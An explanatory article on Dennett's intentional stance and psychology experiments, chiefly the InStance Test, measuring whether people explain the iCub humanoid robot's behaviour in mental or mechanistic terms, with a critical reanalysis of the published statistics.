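# Do people adopt the intentional stance toward the iCub robot?

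## Dennett's three stances and the iCub robot

The intentional stance is a strategy for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) introduced the idea in 1971 as part of an analysis of what belief is. Nearly half a century later, Agnieszka Wykowska and fellow psychologists at the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Genoa began testing when people take the intentional stance toward iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child, and when they explain its behaviour by its programming and mechanics instead.

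iCub suits this question because it invites both kinds of explanation. It has a face, it turns its head and eyes toward things, and it reaches for objects with jointed fingers, yet the people who meet it know that engineers built it. When a friend holds out a glass of water, an explanation by wants and beliefs comes at once. When a coffee machine stops pouring, hardly anyone supposes that it means to be unkind. With iCub either reading is open. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, ask why people regard social robots as mere artefacts and still deal with them as if they were real agents, and they look to Dennett's stances for the answer.

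### One chess computer, three kinds of prediction

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, took a chess-playing computer as the main example, and asked how an opponent might predict its next move.

An opponent taking the physical stance would predict the machine's reply from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits. This would work in principle but would be absurdly laborious. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when someone predicts that the computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

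From the design stance, the opponent would ignore what the circuits are made of and ask what the makers built the machine to do. Anyone who has the program can work out the machine's reply by following the instructions, provided every part works. People often make such predictions with little effort. They can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at it, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. These predictions fail when the object is broken, and then only the physical stance will help.

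Someone playing against a chess computer takes the intentional stance by working out the best move, given the goal of checkmate, the rules and the position, and expecting the computer to make it. The player assumes that the machine works as designed and also that the design is good. This is riskier than assuming only the first, but Dennett thought the intentional stance was the only practical one, because the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance.

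No single stance is the correct one for the computer, and a person can without contradiction take the intentional stance while playing against it, the design stance while improving its program and the physical stance while repairing it. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) describes the same shift in everyday use of a smartphone. The phone's owner hears a beep and thinks of a device that signals messages, then gets a silly answer from the voice assistant and asks it why it is so stupid.

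Observers are free to choose a stance, but the choice can be good or bad. Dennett illustrated this with a lectern in *True Believers* (1981), later a chapter of his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and so predict that, being rational, it will stay put. The prediction is correct but useless, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move and chose the belief and the desire to fit. For people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance gives predictions that no other practicable method can. It is easy to find mental terms that fit a piece of behaviour, but on Dennett's account the stance is valuable for what it helps an observer predict.

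### The recipe

The 1981 essay presents the intentional stance as a procedure with steps in a fixed order. An example from the 1971 paper illustrates this procedure. A mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right.

1. Treat the mouse as a rational agent, that is, as something that will do what makes sense given what it believes and wants.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. It has the cat and the cheese in view, so it ought to believe that there is a cat to the left and cheese to the right.
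3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds. It ought to want food, and to want to stay alive.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. It will go right.

The observer works out which beliefs the mouse ought to have from its situation, without looking inside it. Dennett's working rule is to ascribe to a system, as beliefs, all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available to it. The observer takes desires from a short basic list, which for humans includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The observer also has to explain any false beliefs. If a man wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool, the explanation of his error will consist mostly of true beliefs (that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away, that he seems to see a snake).

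Rationality is also a starting assumption, which the observer revises downward as evidence comes in. When a prediction fails, people usually suspect first that the person lacked some information, perhaps because she didn't hear or he doesn't know English. Next they revise their idea of what the person wants, and only then question the person's rationality. Dennett argued that if predictions keep failing, the observer eventually abandons the assumption of rationality and returns to the design stance. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, objects that experiments with robots have largely neglected this part of Dennett's account.

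An observer can follow these four steps without deciding whether the mouse or the computer really has beliefs. In 1971 Dennett set that doubt aside as misplaced, but by 1981 he held that anything reliably and richly predictable in this way is a believer in the full sense.

### Anthropomorphism and theory of mind

Anthropomorphism, the attribution of any kind of human trait to something that is not human, is easy to confuse with the intentional stance. Marchesi and colleagues point out that anthropomorphism is the broader notion. Someone who finds iCub's face sweet, or winces when the robot falls over, is anthropomorphizing, but is not yet using a belief to explain or predict anything. The intentional stance also doesn't require attributing most human traits. Dennett imagined travellers on a distant planet whose inhabitants look and live like nothing on Earth. If natural selection has shaped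 these creatures, the travellers can work out what they need and what they can detect, and use this to predict their behaviour, without crediting them with human hopes or pleasures. The travellers apply only the ideas of rationality, perception and action. Dennett called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing".

Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, reviewed the questionnaires then common in robotics and found that they typically measure how likeable, useful or humanlike a robot seems. None of the standard ones specifically measured the intentional stance. A person could rate iCub as charming and humanlike on such a questionnaire and still explain everything it does by its software.

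Theory of mind is the ability to work out the mental states behind someone's behaviour, including states that differ from one's own or misrepresent the facts. Psychologists test it with the false-belief task. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, trace the task to Dennett's 1978 commentary on a paper about whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Wimmer and Perner turned the idea into an experiment with children in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, built on their puppet play. In the best-known version, as Leslie (2000) tells it, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. The child who has watched this must say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

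The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes that the marble is there. A child who answers that Sally will look in the box, because she wants her marble and thinks it is there, fails the test but has still explained her behaviour by a desire and a belief, even though the belief is the wrong one. The bare answer "in the box" would not show this, since a child might give it by thinking only of where the marble is. Marchesi and colleagues use the case to distinguish adopting the intentional stance from mentalizing, in the sense of working out which particular mental state lies behind a particular act. Mentalizing requires adopting the stance, but a person can adopt the stance and still attribute the wrong mental state.

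A study of theory of mind compares one mental state with another, usually a true belief with a false one. Marchesi and colleagues argue that a study of the intentional stance must instead compare explanations based on mental states with explanations based on design or physics. Their InStance Questionnaire, which the group's later papers call the InStance Test, does this with picture stories about iCub.

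Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that people spend much of their social life inferring hidden mental states. Some argue that people perceive another's intention directly in the movement, and others that understanding grows out of the interaction itself and needs no mind-reading. Marchesi and colleagues don't take a side. They assume only that people sometimes explain one another in mental terms, for instance when an interaction goes wrong, and ask whether people ever explain a robot in the same terms. That seems a fair way to avoid the dispute, but it commits them to studying explicit talk of beliefs and desires, and leaves open how much such talk has to do with how people interact from moment to moment.

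### The robot

iCub stands about 105 centimetres tall and weighs 33 kilograms with its battery, according to Maggiali, Fiorio and colleagues (2019), in *Technical specifications of the iCub platform*. It has 53 degrees of freedom, meaning 53 independent ways in which its joints can move. Three of them belong to the eyes, which hold the robot's cameras, and three to the neck, so that iCub can glance sideways with its head still or turn its whole head toward an object. Small lights behind the face panel form the mouth and eyebrows; *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* describes how they produce facial expressions and imitate lip movements during speech. The second half of the name comes from the man-cub in Kipling's *Jungle Book*. IIT publishes the design as open source, and laboratories in Europe, the United States, Korea and Japan have received more than 30 of the robots.

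Experimenters control iCub through a software system called YARP, which connects their programs to its sensors and motors. They can specify its movements in fine detail, and its hand returns to a commanded position to within a millimetre. For the experiment in *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting*, the researchers set the eye movements to 200 milliseconds and the neck movements to 400, to make the turn of the head look smooth and natural. A human actor could not repeat the same glance exactly for every participant, and this is a large part of the robot's appeal to psychologists. Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng (2016), in *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, argue that with a humanoid robot an experimenter can vary the behaviour or appearance of one partner in an interaction and observe the effect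 on the other.

Sometimes a hidden operator controls a robot that appears to act by itself, a method called Wizard-of-Oz control. This complicates any study of the intentional stance, because participants who suspect that someone is controlling the robot may be attributing beliefs and desires to the operator, who really has them, rather than to the robot. Schellen and Wykowska describe a brain-imaging study by Özdem and colleagues in which participants watched the same robotic avatar, described either as controlled by a person or as following a program. Brain regions associated with mentalizing were more active when participants believed that a person controlled it. Beliefs about what controls a robot can therefore change how people respond to it.

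### The InStance project

Much of the work on iCub and the intentional stance comes from one project, InStance. The European Research Council awarded Wykowska a Starting Grant for it in 2016, according to her IIT staff profile, *Agnieszka Wykowska*. IIT's *Intentional stance for social attunement* lists the project's dates as 2017 to 2022 and its budget as just under €1.5 million.

The project had two linked aims. The first was to find out what makes people attribute mental states to a robot, whether its movements, its eye contact, their culture or their familiarity with robots. The second was to study "social attunement", the project's name for the brain mechanisms used in dealing with others, such as those for following someone's gaze or seeing a room from their position. Wykowska guessed that the two go together. I look where a friend points because I assume she wants to show me something,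 but I may not look where a mechanical arm points. The grant summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, is already based on the assumption that people tend not to attune to machines they regard as mindless, and it warns that robots people don't attune to may work badly as companions. CORDIS's *Intentional stance for social attunement* reports that the group had run more than 80 experiments on human–robot interaction with over 2,800 participants by the end of 2022.

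All of these experiments study the people who face the robot, using iCub as a stimulus that the experimenter can adjust. Marchesi and colleagues state that a person can adopt the intentional stance toward iCub whether or not it has any intentions.

Schellen, Pérez-Osorio and Wykowska describe a typical session in which a participant interacts with iCub while instruments record task performance, eye movements and the brain's electrical activity, measured through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). A questionnaire shows which explanation of the robot's behaviour a person prefers on reflection. Response times can show whether the robot's gaze draws attention before a person has had much time to reflect, but people can follow a robot's gaze without ascribing beliefs to it. EEG can show whether brain activity differs between people who favour mental explanations and those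 who favour mechanical ones, but only after another measure has sorted participants into these groups.

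## The InStance Test: 34 picture stories about iCub

People who take the InStance Test look at short picture stories about iCub, each with two rival explanations, and move a slider toward the one they find more plausible. They are never asked directly whether iCub has beliefs or desires.

Marchesi and colleagues wanted to find out whether people ever prefer the mental explanation. They also wanted a baseline score, so that researchers could later change the robot's behaviour or appearance and see whether this affected the score.

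### Two sentences and a slider

Each story is a row of three photographs showing iCub grasping something, pointing, looking or moving its head. Twenty of the 34 stories show the robot alone, 13 show it with one or two people, and one shows a human arm pointing at an object. The researchers kept iCub's facial expression the same throughout, since a smile or a frown might have biased people toward a mental explanation.

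For a story about a card game, *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) quotes the mechanistic explanation, "iCub was unbalanced for a moment", and the mentalistic one, "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at opponent's cards". Anyone who prefers the mentalistic explanation has to suppose that iCub wants an advantage in the game and expects to gain it by looking, whereas the mechanistic one requires only that iCub briefly lost its balance.

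Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour*, reused all 34 stories to measure how long people took to choose. They give an example from another story, which involves a girl and a ball. The two sentences are "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements" and "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball". The second, mentalistic sentence credits iCub with understanding someone else's desire, which is a good deal more than having a desire of its own.

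These pairs differ in more than their mental vocabulary. The mechanistic sentence describes a fault in the card story but normal functioning in the ball story. The mentalistic sentence in the card story also accuses iCub of cheating, and Spatola and colleagues concede that this moral charge may affect how people answer. There are deeper objections to the contrast between the sentences. Datteri, for example, points out that a person can ascribe a desire to a robot without expecting it to act rationally.

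The slider starts in the middle. The mentalistic sentence is on the left for half of the stories and on the right for the other half, so a habit of pushing the slider one way should largely cancel out. The researchers convert each position to a number from 0 at the mechanistic end to 100 at the mentalistic end, and a person's InStance score is the average of the 34 numbers.

The slider records a participant's preference between two particular sentences. Someone who finds both silly still has to put the slider somewhere, and a participant may prefer the mentalistic sentence only because the mechanistic one fits the pictures badly. Marchesi and colleagues tried to make the two sentences in each pair equally plausible, and they acknowledge that this needs closer study.

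### Checking the wording

Before collecting answers, the researchers gave the sentences to 14 volunteers with degrees in philosophy, who rated each one from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The volunteers saw no pictures and did not know that the sentences were about a robot, because every sentence had "Agent A" as its subject. The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, only slightly below the middle of the scale.

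Marchesi and colleagues treated an average between 4 and 5 as a sign that a sentence was unclear. Of the 15 sentences they flagged as problems, 14 were meant to be mechanistic. They rewrote 15 of their original 35 pairs, and the finished test has 34. Calling the robot "Agent A" may have caused part of the problem, since a sentence about Agent A losing balance could also describe a person stumbling.

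They describe no second round of ratings, however, so the averages of 8.2 and 4.3 apply only to the draft sentences. Spatola and colleagues later cite the same averages as evidence that the sentences were properly mechanistic or mentalistic. For the mechanistic sentences, 4.3 is weak evidence even about the drafts. If some of the finished ones still sound partly mentalistic, a participant who chooses them has not clearly rejected a mental explanation.

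### What the first 106 people answered

The first participants were 106 Italian speakers aged 18 to 72, who took the test online. Their average InStance score was 40.73, on the mechanistic side of the midpoint. Averages for single stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, so people explained the same robot's behavior very differently depending on the story. Participants in another study, *In natural interaction with embodied robots*, answered the questions about two robot characters, averaging 40.4 for Jimmy and 37.9 for Dylan. An average of about 40 therefore doesn't seem unique to the first sample.

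Marchesi and colleagues found that age, gender, education and numbers of children and siblings made no detectable difference to the score. The 17 people with some experience with robots averaged 36.69, compared with 41.50 for the 89 without any, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance with so few experienced people.

Participants also took two tests of the ability to read other people's mental states. In one they chose the adjective that best described a pair of photographed eyes, and in the other they picked the right ending for a wordless cartoon. Scores on these tests did not correlate with the InStance score. This tells us little, because almost everyone did very well on both tests, so the scores varied too little to predict much.

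### How far the 34 stories measure one thing

Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of internal consistency, was 0.83 for the test. It indicates how far people who give high answers on some items also give high answers on the others. The formula for a test with k items is

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

Variance measures how spread out people's answers are. If answers to different stories were unrelated, the variance of the total score would equal the sum of the stories' variances, and alpha would be 0. When answers rise and fall together, the variance of the total is larger than that sum, and alpha moves toward 1.

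Cronbach's alpha can be recalculated from the published figures. The variances of the 34 stories add up to about 47,700, and the variance of people's total scores is about 245,000, a ratio of 0.195. Alpha is therefore 34/33 × (1 − 0.195) = 0.83, which matches the published value. Removing any one story leaves alpha at 0.82 or 0.83.

An alpha of 0.83 is good by the usual standards, and Marchesi and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire is uniform and reliable. But alpha also rises with the number of items. With 34 stories, an alpha of 0.83 implies an average correlation between two stories of only about 0.13. A ten-story test with the same average correlation would have an alpha of about 0.59. The total score is fairly stable because it pools many weakly related answers, and a test with a high alpha can still contain two or more separate groups of stories.

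Answers to single stories also tended toward the extremes. One story had an average of 52.42, near the middle of the slider, but a standard deviation of 42.11. The standard deviation would have been about 29 if people had spread their answers evenly along the slider, and 50 if half had gone to each end, so most of them must have picked a side. Marchesi and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted a curve to all the raw answers of the 89 people unfamiliar with robots. They mention a suggestion by the philosopher Donald Davidson that might explain it: people have one vocabulary for mindless things and another for thinking agents, and perhaps no good way to describe what lies between.

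If participants had moved every slider all the way to one end, the overall average score of 40.73 would mean they chose the mentalistic sentence for about 14 of the 34 stories.

### Comparing the average with 0 and with 50

Marchesi and colleagues tested whether the average score of 40.73 differed from 0, the fully mechanistic end of the scale, to show that people sometimes adopt the intentional stance toward iCub. It did, by 28.80 standard errors (the t value). A standard error is how far a sample's average typically falls from the true average.

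That comparison was almost certain to give a significant result. No answer can be lower than 0, so the average could equal 0 only if all 106 people had pushed the slider to the mechanistic end for all 34 stories. If they had overwhelmingly favoured the mechanistic sentences, stray movements of the slider could still have produced an average of 5. With a standard deviation of 10 between people, that average would have been about five standard errors above 0 and highly significant.

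The midpoint is a more informative standard, because an average of 50 would mean that participants favoured neither kind of sentence overall. Dividing the average score, 40.73, by the published t value, 28.80, gives a standard error of about 1.41 points. The average is 9.27 points below 50, which is more than six standard errors. Participants leaned toward mechanistic explanations by more than chance could plausibly produce.

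The results for individual stories support the claim that people sometimes prefer a mental explanation. Nine of the 34 stories averaged above 50, the midpoint of the scale. Some of these were too close to 50 to show a preference, but people clearly preferred the mentalistic sentence for the four stories that averaged 65 or more. Each of those four averages is at least four standard errors above 50, and the highest, 78.16, is more than nine above.

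Marchesi and colleagues also divided the 89 people unfamiliar with robots by score. Sixty-two scored below 50 and 27 above it, a split too uneven to attribute to chance. They also found that each group's average differed significantly from 50, but this was almost guaranteed because they had used 50 as the dividing line.

The "mechanistic" group averaged 34.19 and the "mentalistic" group 58.27. If everyone had used only the ends of the slider, these averages would mean choosing the mentalistic sentence for about 12 and 20 of the 34 stories, respectively. The scores of the 89 people also followed a normal distribution, with no gap at 50 between the two groups. A "mentalistic" participant therefore mixes the two kinds of explanation and leans slightly toward the mental kind. This matters for interpreting later experiments that sort people by their InStance scores.

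### Stories with another person in them

The published item table gives each story's average and the number of people in its pictures, so readers can easily compare the averages by number of people. Marchesi and colleagues did not make this comparison.

| People in the pictures | Stories | Average score | Stories averaging above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 34.8 | 1 |
| One | 11 | 54.3 | 8 |
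| Two | 2 | 28.8 | 0 |

The top row includes the story with the human arm. Eight of the nine stories that averaged above 50 show iCub with one person. Stories with one person averaged almost 20 points higher than stories with none. That gap is about 3.7 times its standard error if each story counts as one observation.

Marchesi and colleagues nevertheless reported no difference between "social" and "individual" stories. They based this on a principal-components analysis, which finds groups of items on which people's answers go up and down together. They extracted three components and reasoned that if the number of people in the pictures mattered, stories with the same number of people would belong to the same component. The stories did not group this way, and the three components together accounted for only 30 per cent of the variation in the answers.

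These two results are compatible because the components depend on the correlations between stories, which don't reflect how high the average scores are. Adding 20 points to everyone's answer on every one-person story would raise the averages of those stories but leave the correlations, and therefore the components, unchanged. So the analysis could show that people who favour mental explanations for one social story don't especially favour them for the others, but not that social and one-person stories receive equal scores. On average, their scores differ.

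The averages don't prove that having a person in the story causes mental explanations, either. Each story has its own action and its own pair of sentences, so stories with and without a person differ in other ways too. A second character also gives the mentalistic sentence more to describe, such as a girl wanting a ball. The two stories with two people averaged lower than the robot-only stories, and three of the eleven one-person stories averaged below 40. Something about the one-person stories favours mental explanations, but it could be the interaction, the wording or the kind of action iCub performs.

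### The revised test

In 2021 Spatola and colleagues re-examined what the stories have in common, using a larger sample. They gave a French translation of all 34 stories to 353 French speakers with an average age of 22. They removed two stories because 23 participants had called them confusing, then ran a factor analysis on the other 32. Like the earlier method, factor analysis looks for groups of items whose answers vary together, but it treats each group as the effect of an unobserved variable, called a factor.

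The researchers shortened the test in rounds. In each round, they discarded any factor whose stories had an alpha below 0.7 and any story that did not improve its factor's alpha, then ran the analysis again. They stopped when the result no longer changed. Of the thirteen stories left, they dropped one that belonged to both remaining factors, which left six in each. Spatola and colleagues call these the social robot factor, whose stories show iCub interacting with people, and the isolated robot factor, whose stories show it acting alone. Their alphas were 0.77 and 0.74, respectable for so few items.

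A second sample of 135 French speakers then answered only these 12 stories. The averages were much the same in both samples.

| Sample | Social stories | Isolated stories |
|---|---|---|
| 353 French speakers | 50.78 | 30.62 |
| 135 French speakers | 49.19 | 28.35 |

The gap of about 20 points is close to the one between one-person and robot-only stories in the Italian data. Three samples in two languages agree, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of the first sample. However, all three samples answered stories from the same set, so any peculiarity of the wording could have carried over.

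The earlier analysis may have missed the two factors for technical reasons. It had 106 participants, about three per story, whereas the rule of thumb that Spatola and colleagues followed calls for ten. It also used a procedure that keeps the components uncorrelated. The 2021 analysis let the factors correlate, and their correlation was 0.55, so people who explained iCub's behavior in mental terms when it was with others tended to do so when it was alone too. Spatola and colleagues also dropped 22 of the 34 stories, keeping those that grouped most clearly, so two factors describe the remaining 12 better than they would describe the original test.

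Even for those 12, the evidence for two factors is not overwhelming, and it is much weaker than the evidence for the difference in averages. In the second sample, a two-factor model fitted the answers only slightly better than a one-factor model, with a comparative fit index of 0.92 against 0.90 (1 is a perfect fit and 0.90 is the usual minimum). Spatola and colleagues leave open whether the factors are separate dimensions or two sides of the same tendency.

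The surviving stories are also hard to match to the original table. In the 2019 table, two of the social group's item numbers belong to stories without people, and two of the isolated group's belong to stories with people. The stories were presumably in a different order. Because the numbers don't match, readers can't combine the two papers' figures story by story.

In the revised study, people also differed in how much their answers depended on whether iCub was with someone. Spatola and colleagues used the answers to sort the 353 participants into three clusters. One cluster gave low scores to both the social and the isolated stories (21 and 10), and another gave fairly high scores to both (70 and 53). The middle cluster averaged 53 on the social stories but only 24 on the isolated ones. Their overall average was on the mechanistic side, but they slightly favored mental-state explanations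 when iCub was with someone.

For the same reason, an overall InStance score depends partly on which stories the test contains. Of the original 34 stories, 21 show no person or only an arm. If half the stories had been robot-only and half one-person, with the same average for each type, the overall score would have been about 44.5 instead of 40.73, which is still below the midpoint.

### Links with other questionnaires

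A test of the intentional stance should partly agree with measures of related attitudes. In the larger sample, Spatola and colleagues asked people to rate how well words such as "self-reliant", "warm" and "alive" described iCub. Scores on both groups of stories correlated at about 0.4 with the ratings of agency, the part of the questionnaire closest to the intentional stance. In the second sample, participants rated NAO or Pepper instead, and the correlation with agency fell to 0.22 for the social stories and 0.08 for the isolated ones. So the test seems to reflect how people see iCub more than how they see robots in general.

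People who enjoy demanding thought gave somewhat more mentalistic answers, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.26. In their introduction, Spatola and colleagues had argued that such people should be less inclined to the intentional stance, because they would take the trouble to find a more accurate, mechanistic explanation. The researchers still count the result as support for their hypothesis, now arguing that these people look for explanations that make a robot predictable. Because their reasoning could explain either result, this one gives it little support, and the correlations are small anyway.

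The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether the test is uncorrelated with things it isn't supposed to measure. Without that check, we can't tell from the correlations with anthropomorphism how much of the InStance score is due to the intentional stance and how much to a general readiness to see iCub as humanlike.

### Why the test has no human control

To interpret the score of 40.73, Marchesi and colleagues tried to compare it with what people would say about a human in the same stories. They gave up because their mechanistic sentences mention things like the calibration of motors, which make no sense as explanations of a person's behavior. Rewriting the sentences to suit a person would not have helped, because any difference in the scores could then have come from the new wording.

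The researchers also prepared a version with a human actor in iCub's place. The actor had to copy the robot's postures and restricted expression to match the original photographs. Participants said afterwards that the task was very strange and that the person looked robotic and unnatural. The researchers suspect that the stiff poses and mechanical descriptions dehumanized the actor. A low score for such an actor would be weak evidence of how people explain ordinary human behaviour.

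Replacing iCub with a robot that doesn't resemble a person causes the opposite problem. Many of the mentalistic sentences depend on a humanlike body. Those about where iCub is looking or its surprise at seeing something, for example, make no sense if the robot has no eyes. Studying such robots requires other materials, so Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026) built their own experimental platform, described in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*.

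The test can therefore show that people lean toward mechanistic explanations of iCub but reject them for particular stories. Alone, it can't show whether 40.73 is high or low for a robot, or how far it is below the score a person would receive. Members of the group later compared iCub with a human by replacing the fixed pairs of sentences with another way for participants to describe the pictures.

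## Describing a human and iCub side by side

In *Human vs Humanoid* (2021), Serena Marchesi and other members of Wykowska's group compared iCub with a person. Participants judged whether a description fitted the behaviour of a human or of a humanoid robot, rather than choosing between two sentences as before. Some descriptions were mentalistic and others mechanistic. The researchers recorded how often people accepted each kind and how quickly they answered.

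People were more likely to accept mentalistic descriptions than mechanistic ones for the human, and the reverse was true for the robot. So people seem to explain the robot and the human differently, which the InStance score alone could not show.

However, the new format still has the problem that made the 2019 human control unworkable, because people will reject a description that sounds absurd for a person whichever stance they take. Spatola and colleagues still cited this problem in 2022 to explain why their own experiments had no human condition. Part of the gap between human and robot may therefore arise because mechanistic language sounds wrong when it describes people.

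### Similar ratings for a human and a robot

Mentalistic language makes sense for both agents, so one way around the problem is to ask only about intentions. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) had already tried this in Sweden in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*. They gave 90 university students eight pictures set in a kitchen, each with a caption about someone called Ellis. Ellis was a person for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Half of the behaviours were desirable, such as mopping the floor or making a fantastic cake, and half were undesirable, such as breaking a glass or lying about having cooked the dinner.

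The students rated how intentional each behaviour was on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.14 for the human and 4.16 for the robot. They thought the human had slightly more control over the behaviour (4.61 against 4.08). They also rated seven kinds of cause, such as a conscious goal, a personality trait or an uncontrollable event. These ratings differed significantly between the human and the robot in only 12 of more than 50 comparisons.

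The average intention ratings match because two opposite differences cancel out. Students rated the desirable behaviours as more intentional in the human, at 5.40 against 5.00. The overall averages imply that the undesirable behaviours scored about 2.9 for the human and 3.3 for the robot. Thellman and colleagues suggest that people see robots as more inclined than humans to do undesirable things on purpose. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, reach a related conclusion, that people take the intentional stance toward a robot especially when it departs from social norms.

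That explanation fits the Swedish ratings poorly. The ratings differed significantly for three undesirable behaviours (burning the cake, breaking the glass and being frustrated over cooking), but not for lying about the dinner, the clearest breach of a norm. Perhaps the students were less sure about the robot. They know that people rarely break glasses on purpose, but it is harder to say what a robot does on purpose, and people who are unsure tend to choose ratings near the middle of the scale.

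Thellman and colleagues do report that the students were less confident about the robot, but they never asked anyone how confident they felt. They inferred it from lower agreement between raters, and people can disagree with one another while each feels certain. Their index of agreement, the intraclass correlation, was 0.99 for the human's intentions and 0.97 for the robot's, where 1 is perfect agreement. The difference looks trivial because the index describes the average of more than 40 raters, and averaging over so many people pushes almost any figure toward 1. The agreement between individual raters is roughly

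r = (F − 1) / (F + n − 1)

where n is the number of raters and F is the published ratio between how much the behaviours differ and how much the raters' answers vary for other reasons. With F = 162.4 and n = 47, r is about 0.77 for the human. With F = 41.7 and n = 43, it is about 0.49 for the robot. So the students agreed considerably less about what the robot did intentionally than the published figures suggest, whether or not each of them felt unsure.

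### Why the question format matters

The Swedish students gave a robot and a human equal ratings for intention, while participants in *Human vs Humanoid* leaned toward mechanistic descriptions of the robot, but the same people could respond in both ways.

Suppose a participant finds "Ellis wants a clean floor" 70 per cent plausible whether Ellis is a person or a robot, but finds "Ellis is running its cleaning program" 5 per cent plausible for the person and 90 per cent plausible for the robot. If researchers ask only about the first sentence, they will find no difference between the agents. If they make the participant choose between the two sentences, as the InStance Test does, the participant will choose the desire for the person and the program for the robot. A forced choice records only which explanation the participant finds more plausible, so someone can get a low InStance score and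 still find the mentalistic sentences fairly plausible.

Thellman and colleagues gave students little chance to express the design stance. They took their seven kinds of cause from a psychological model of how people explain human behaviour, and none refers to a program or a mechanism. A student who thought that the robot mopped because someone had programmed it to had no obvious way to record this, and might have chosen "a conscious goal" instead. The captions also described Ellis as lying or being happy, so the students had to accept some mental language before they rated anything.

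Each student also saw only one agent. Someone who rates only a robot may mean "quite intentional, for a robot", and the same rating would then indicate less intentionality than it does for a person. Thellman and colleagues assumed that the words meant the same thing to both groups but acknowledged that their design could not rule out a difference.

*Human vs Humanoid* falls between the two formats. Its participants judged whether descriptions fit, but some of the descriptions were mechanistic, so the experiment could measure how readily people applied these to the robot. This makes it the better of the two guides to which stance people prefer toward a robot.

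### First response or one option among two

People's preference for mechanistic descriptions of iCub doesn't show how they choose them. They might first see iCub as wanting or intending something, then correct themselves when they remember that it is a machine. Or they might have both a mental and a mechanistic explanation available from the start and choose the one that fits better.

The group's papers differ on whether people take the intentional stance toward robots by default. In 2019 Marchesi and colleagues wrote that the stance might be a default way to explain a robot's behaviour, but also that people are free to choose a stance, depending on which explanation works best. Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues (2021), in *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, proposed that a humanoid robot creates a conflict between a natural tendency to take the intentional stance and the knowledge that robots are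 artefacts. Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2024), in *Type of Education Affects Individuals’ Adoption of Intentional Stance Towards Robots*, called the stance the default toward humans but not necessarily toward robots, citing evidence that brain regions involved in mentalizing respond to human partners and not to artificial ones.

Response times could help show whether people first adopt the intentional stance toward a robot and then correct it, or go straight to the design stance, because correcting a first impression should take time. People who start with the intentional stance should accept mentalistic descriptions of the robot faster than mechanistic ones, and the reverse should hold if they go straight to the design stance. In *Human vs Humanoid*, people responded faster to mentalistic descriptions of the human than to mechanistic ones, but the researchers found no difference for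 the robot. They concluded that the two stances are comparable as the "best fit" for a humanoid robot, at least at the level that response times measure.

This is weak evidence that both stances are equally available, because response times to these stories vary a lot and a test can miss a real difference. In one condition of the 2022 experiments by Spatola and colleagues, people chose mentalistic sentences about iCub 69 milliseconds faster than mechanistic ones. The difference was not significant, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 211 milliseconds faster to 72 slower, so the result is compatible with a real advantage of 200 milliseconds.

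An average can also hide differences between people. In *Human vs Humanoid*, participants with a strong tendency to anthropomorphize accepted mentalistic descriptions faster. If others accepted mechanistic ones faster, the two patterns would cancel out in the average, even though hardly anyone would have found both stances equally easy.

Roselli and colleagues call both stances "equally likely" to explain the robot's behaviour, yet people accepted mechanistic descriptions of it more often. People usually answer fastest when they are sure. In *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, for example, participants moved the slider sooner when they put it near either end than when they left it near the middle. One would therefore expect people to respond faster to the kind of description they prefer. They did so for the human but not for the robot. Perhaps mentalistic descriptions come to mind more easily than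 their acceptance rate suggests, or perhaps people hesitate over any description of a robot.

### Judging iCub with a pattern in mind

Spatola and colleagues tested the default idea more directly by giving people a second task to do at the same time. If correcting a first impression takes mental effort, people whose attention is divided should stay closer to it.

Spatola and colleagues' first experiment, with 79 participants, had no extra task. Participants saw pictures of iCub with either a mechanistic or a mentalistic description, then saw a description of the other kind, and pressed a key to keep the first or switch to the second. They switched from mechanistic to mentalistic 374 milliseconds faster than in the opposite direction. The researchers take this as a sign that the mentalistic reading is the default. But this experiment used all 34 stories, including nine in which the two descriptions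 differ in length by more than 15 characters. The researchers dropped those nine from the later experiments because the difference might bias the answers.

In each of the other three experiments, 72 participants had to remember a simple or complex grid of black and white squares and say whether a second grid matched it. They also saw a story about iCub for five seconds and chose between the story's two descriptions. The experiments differed in when participants had to hold the grid in memory.

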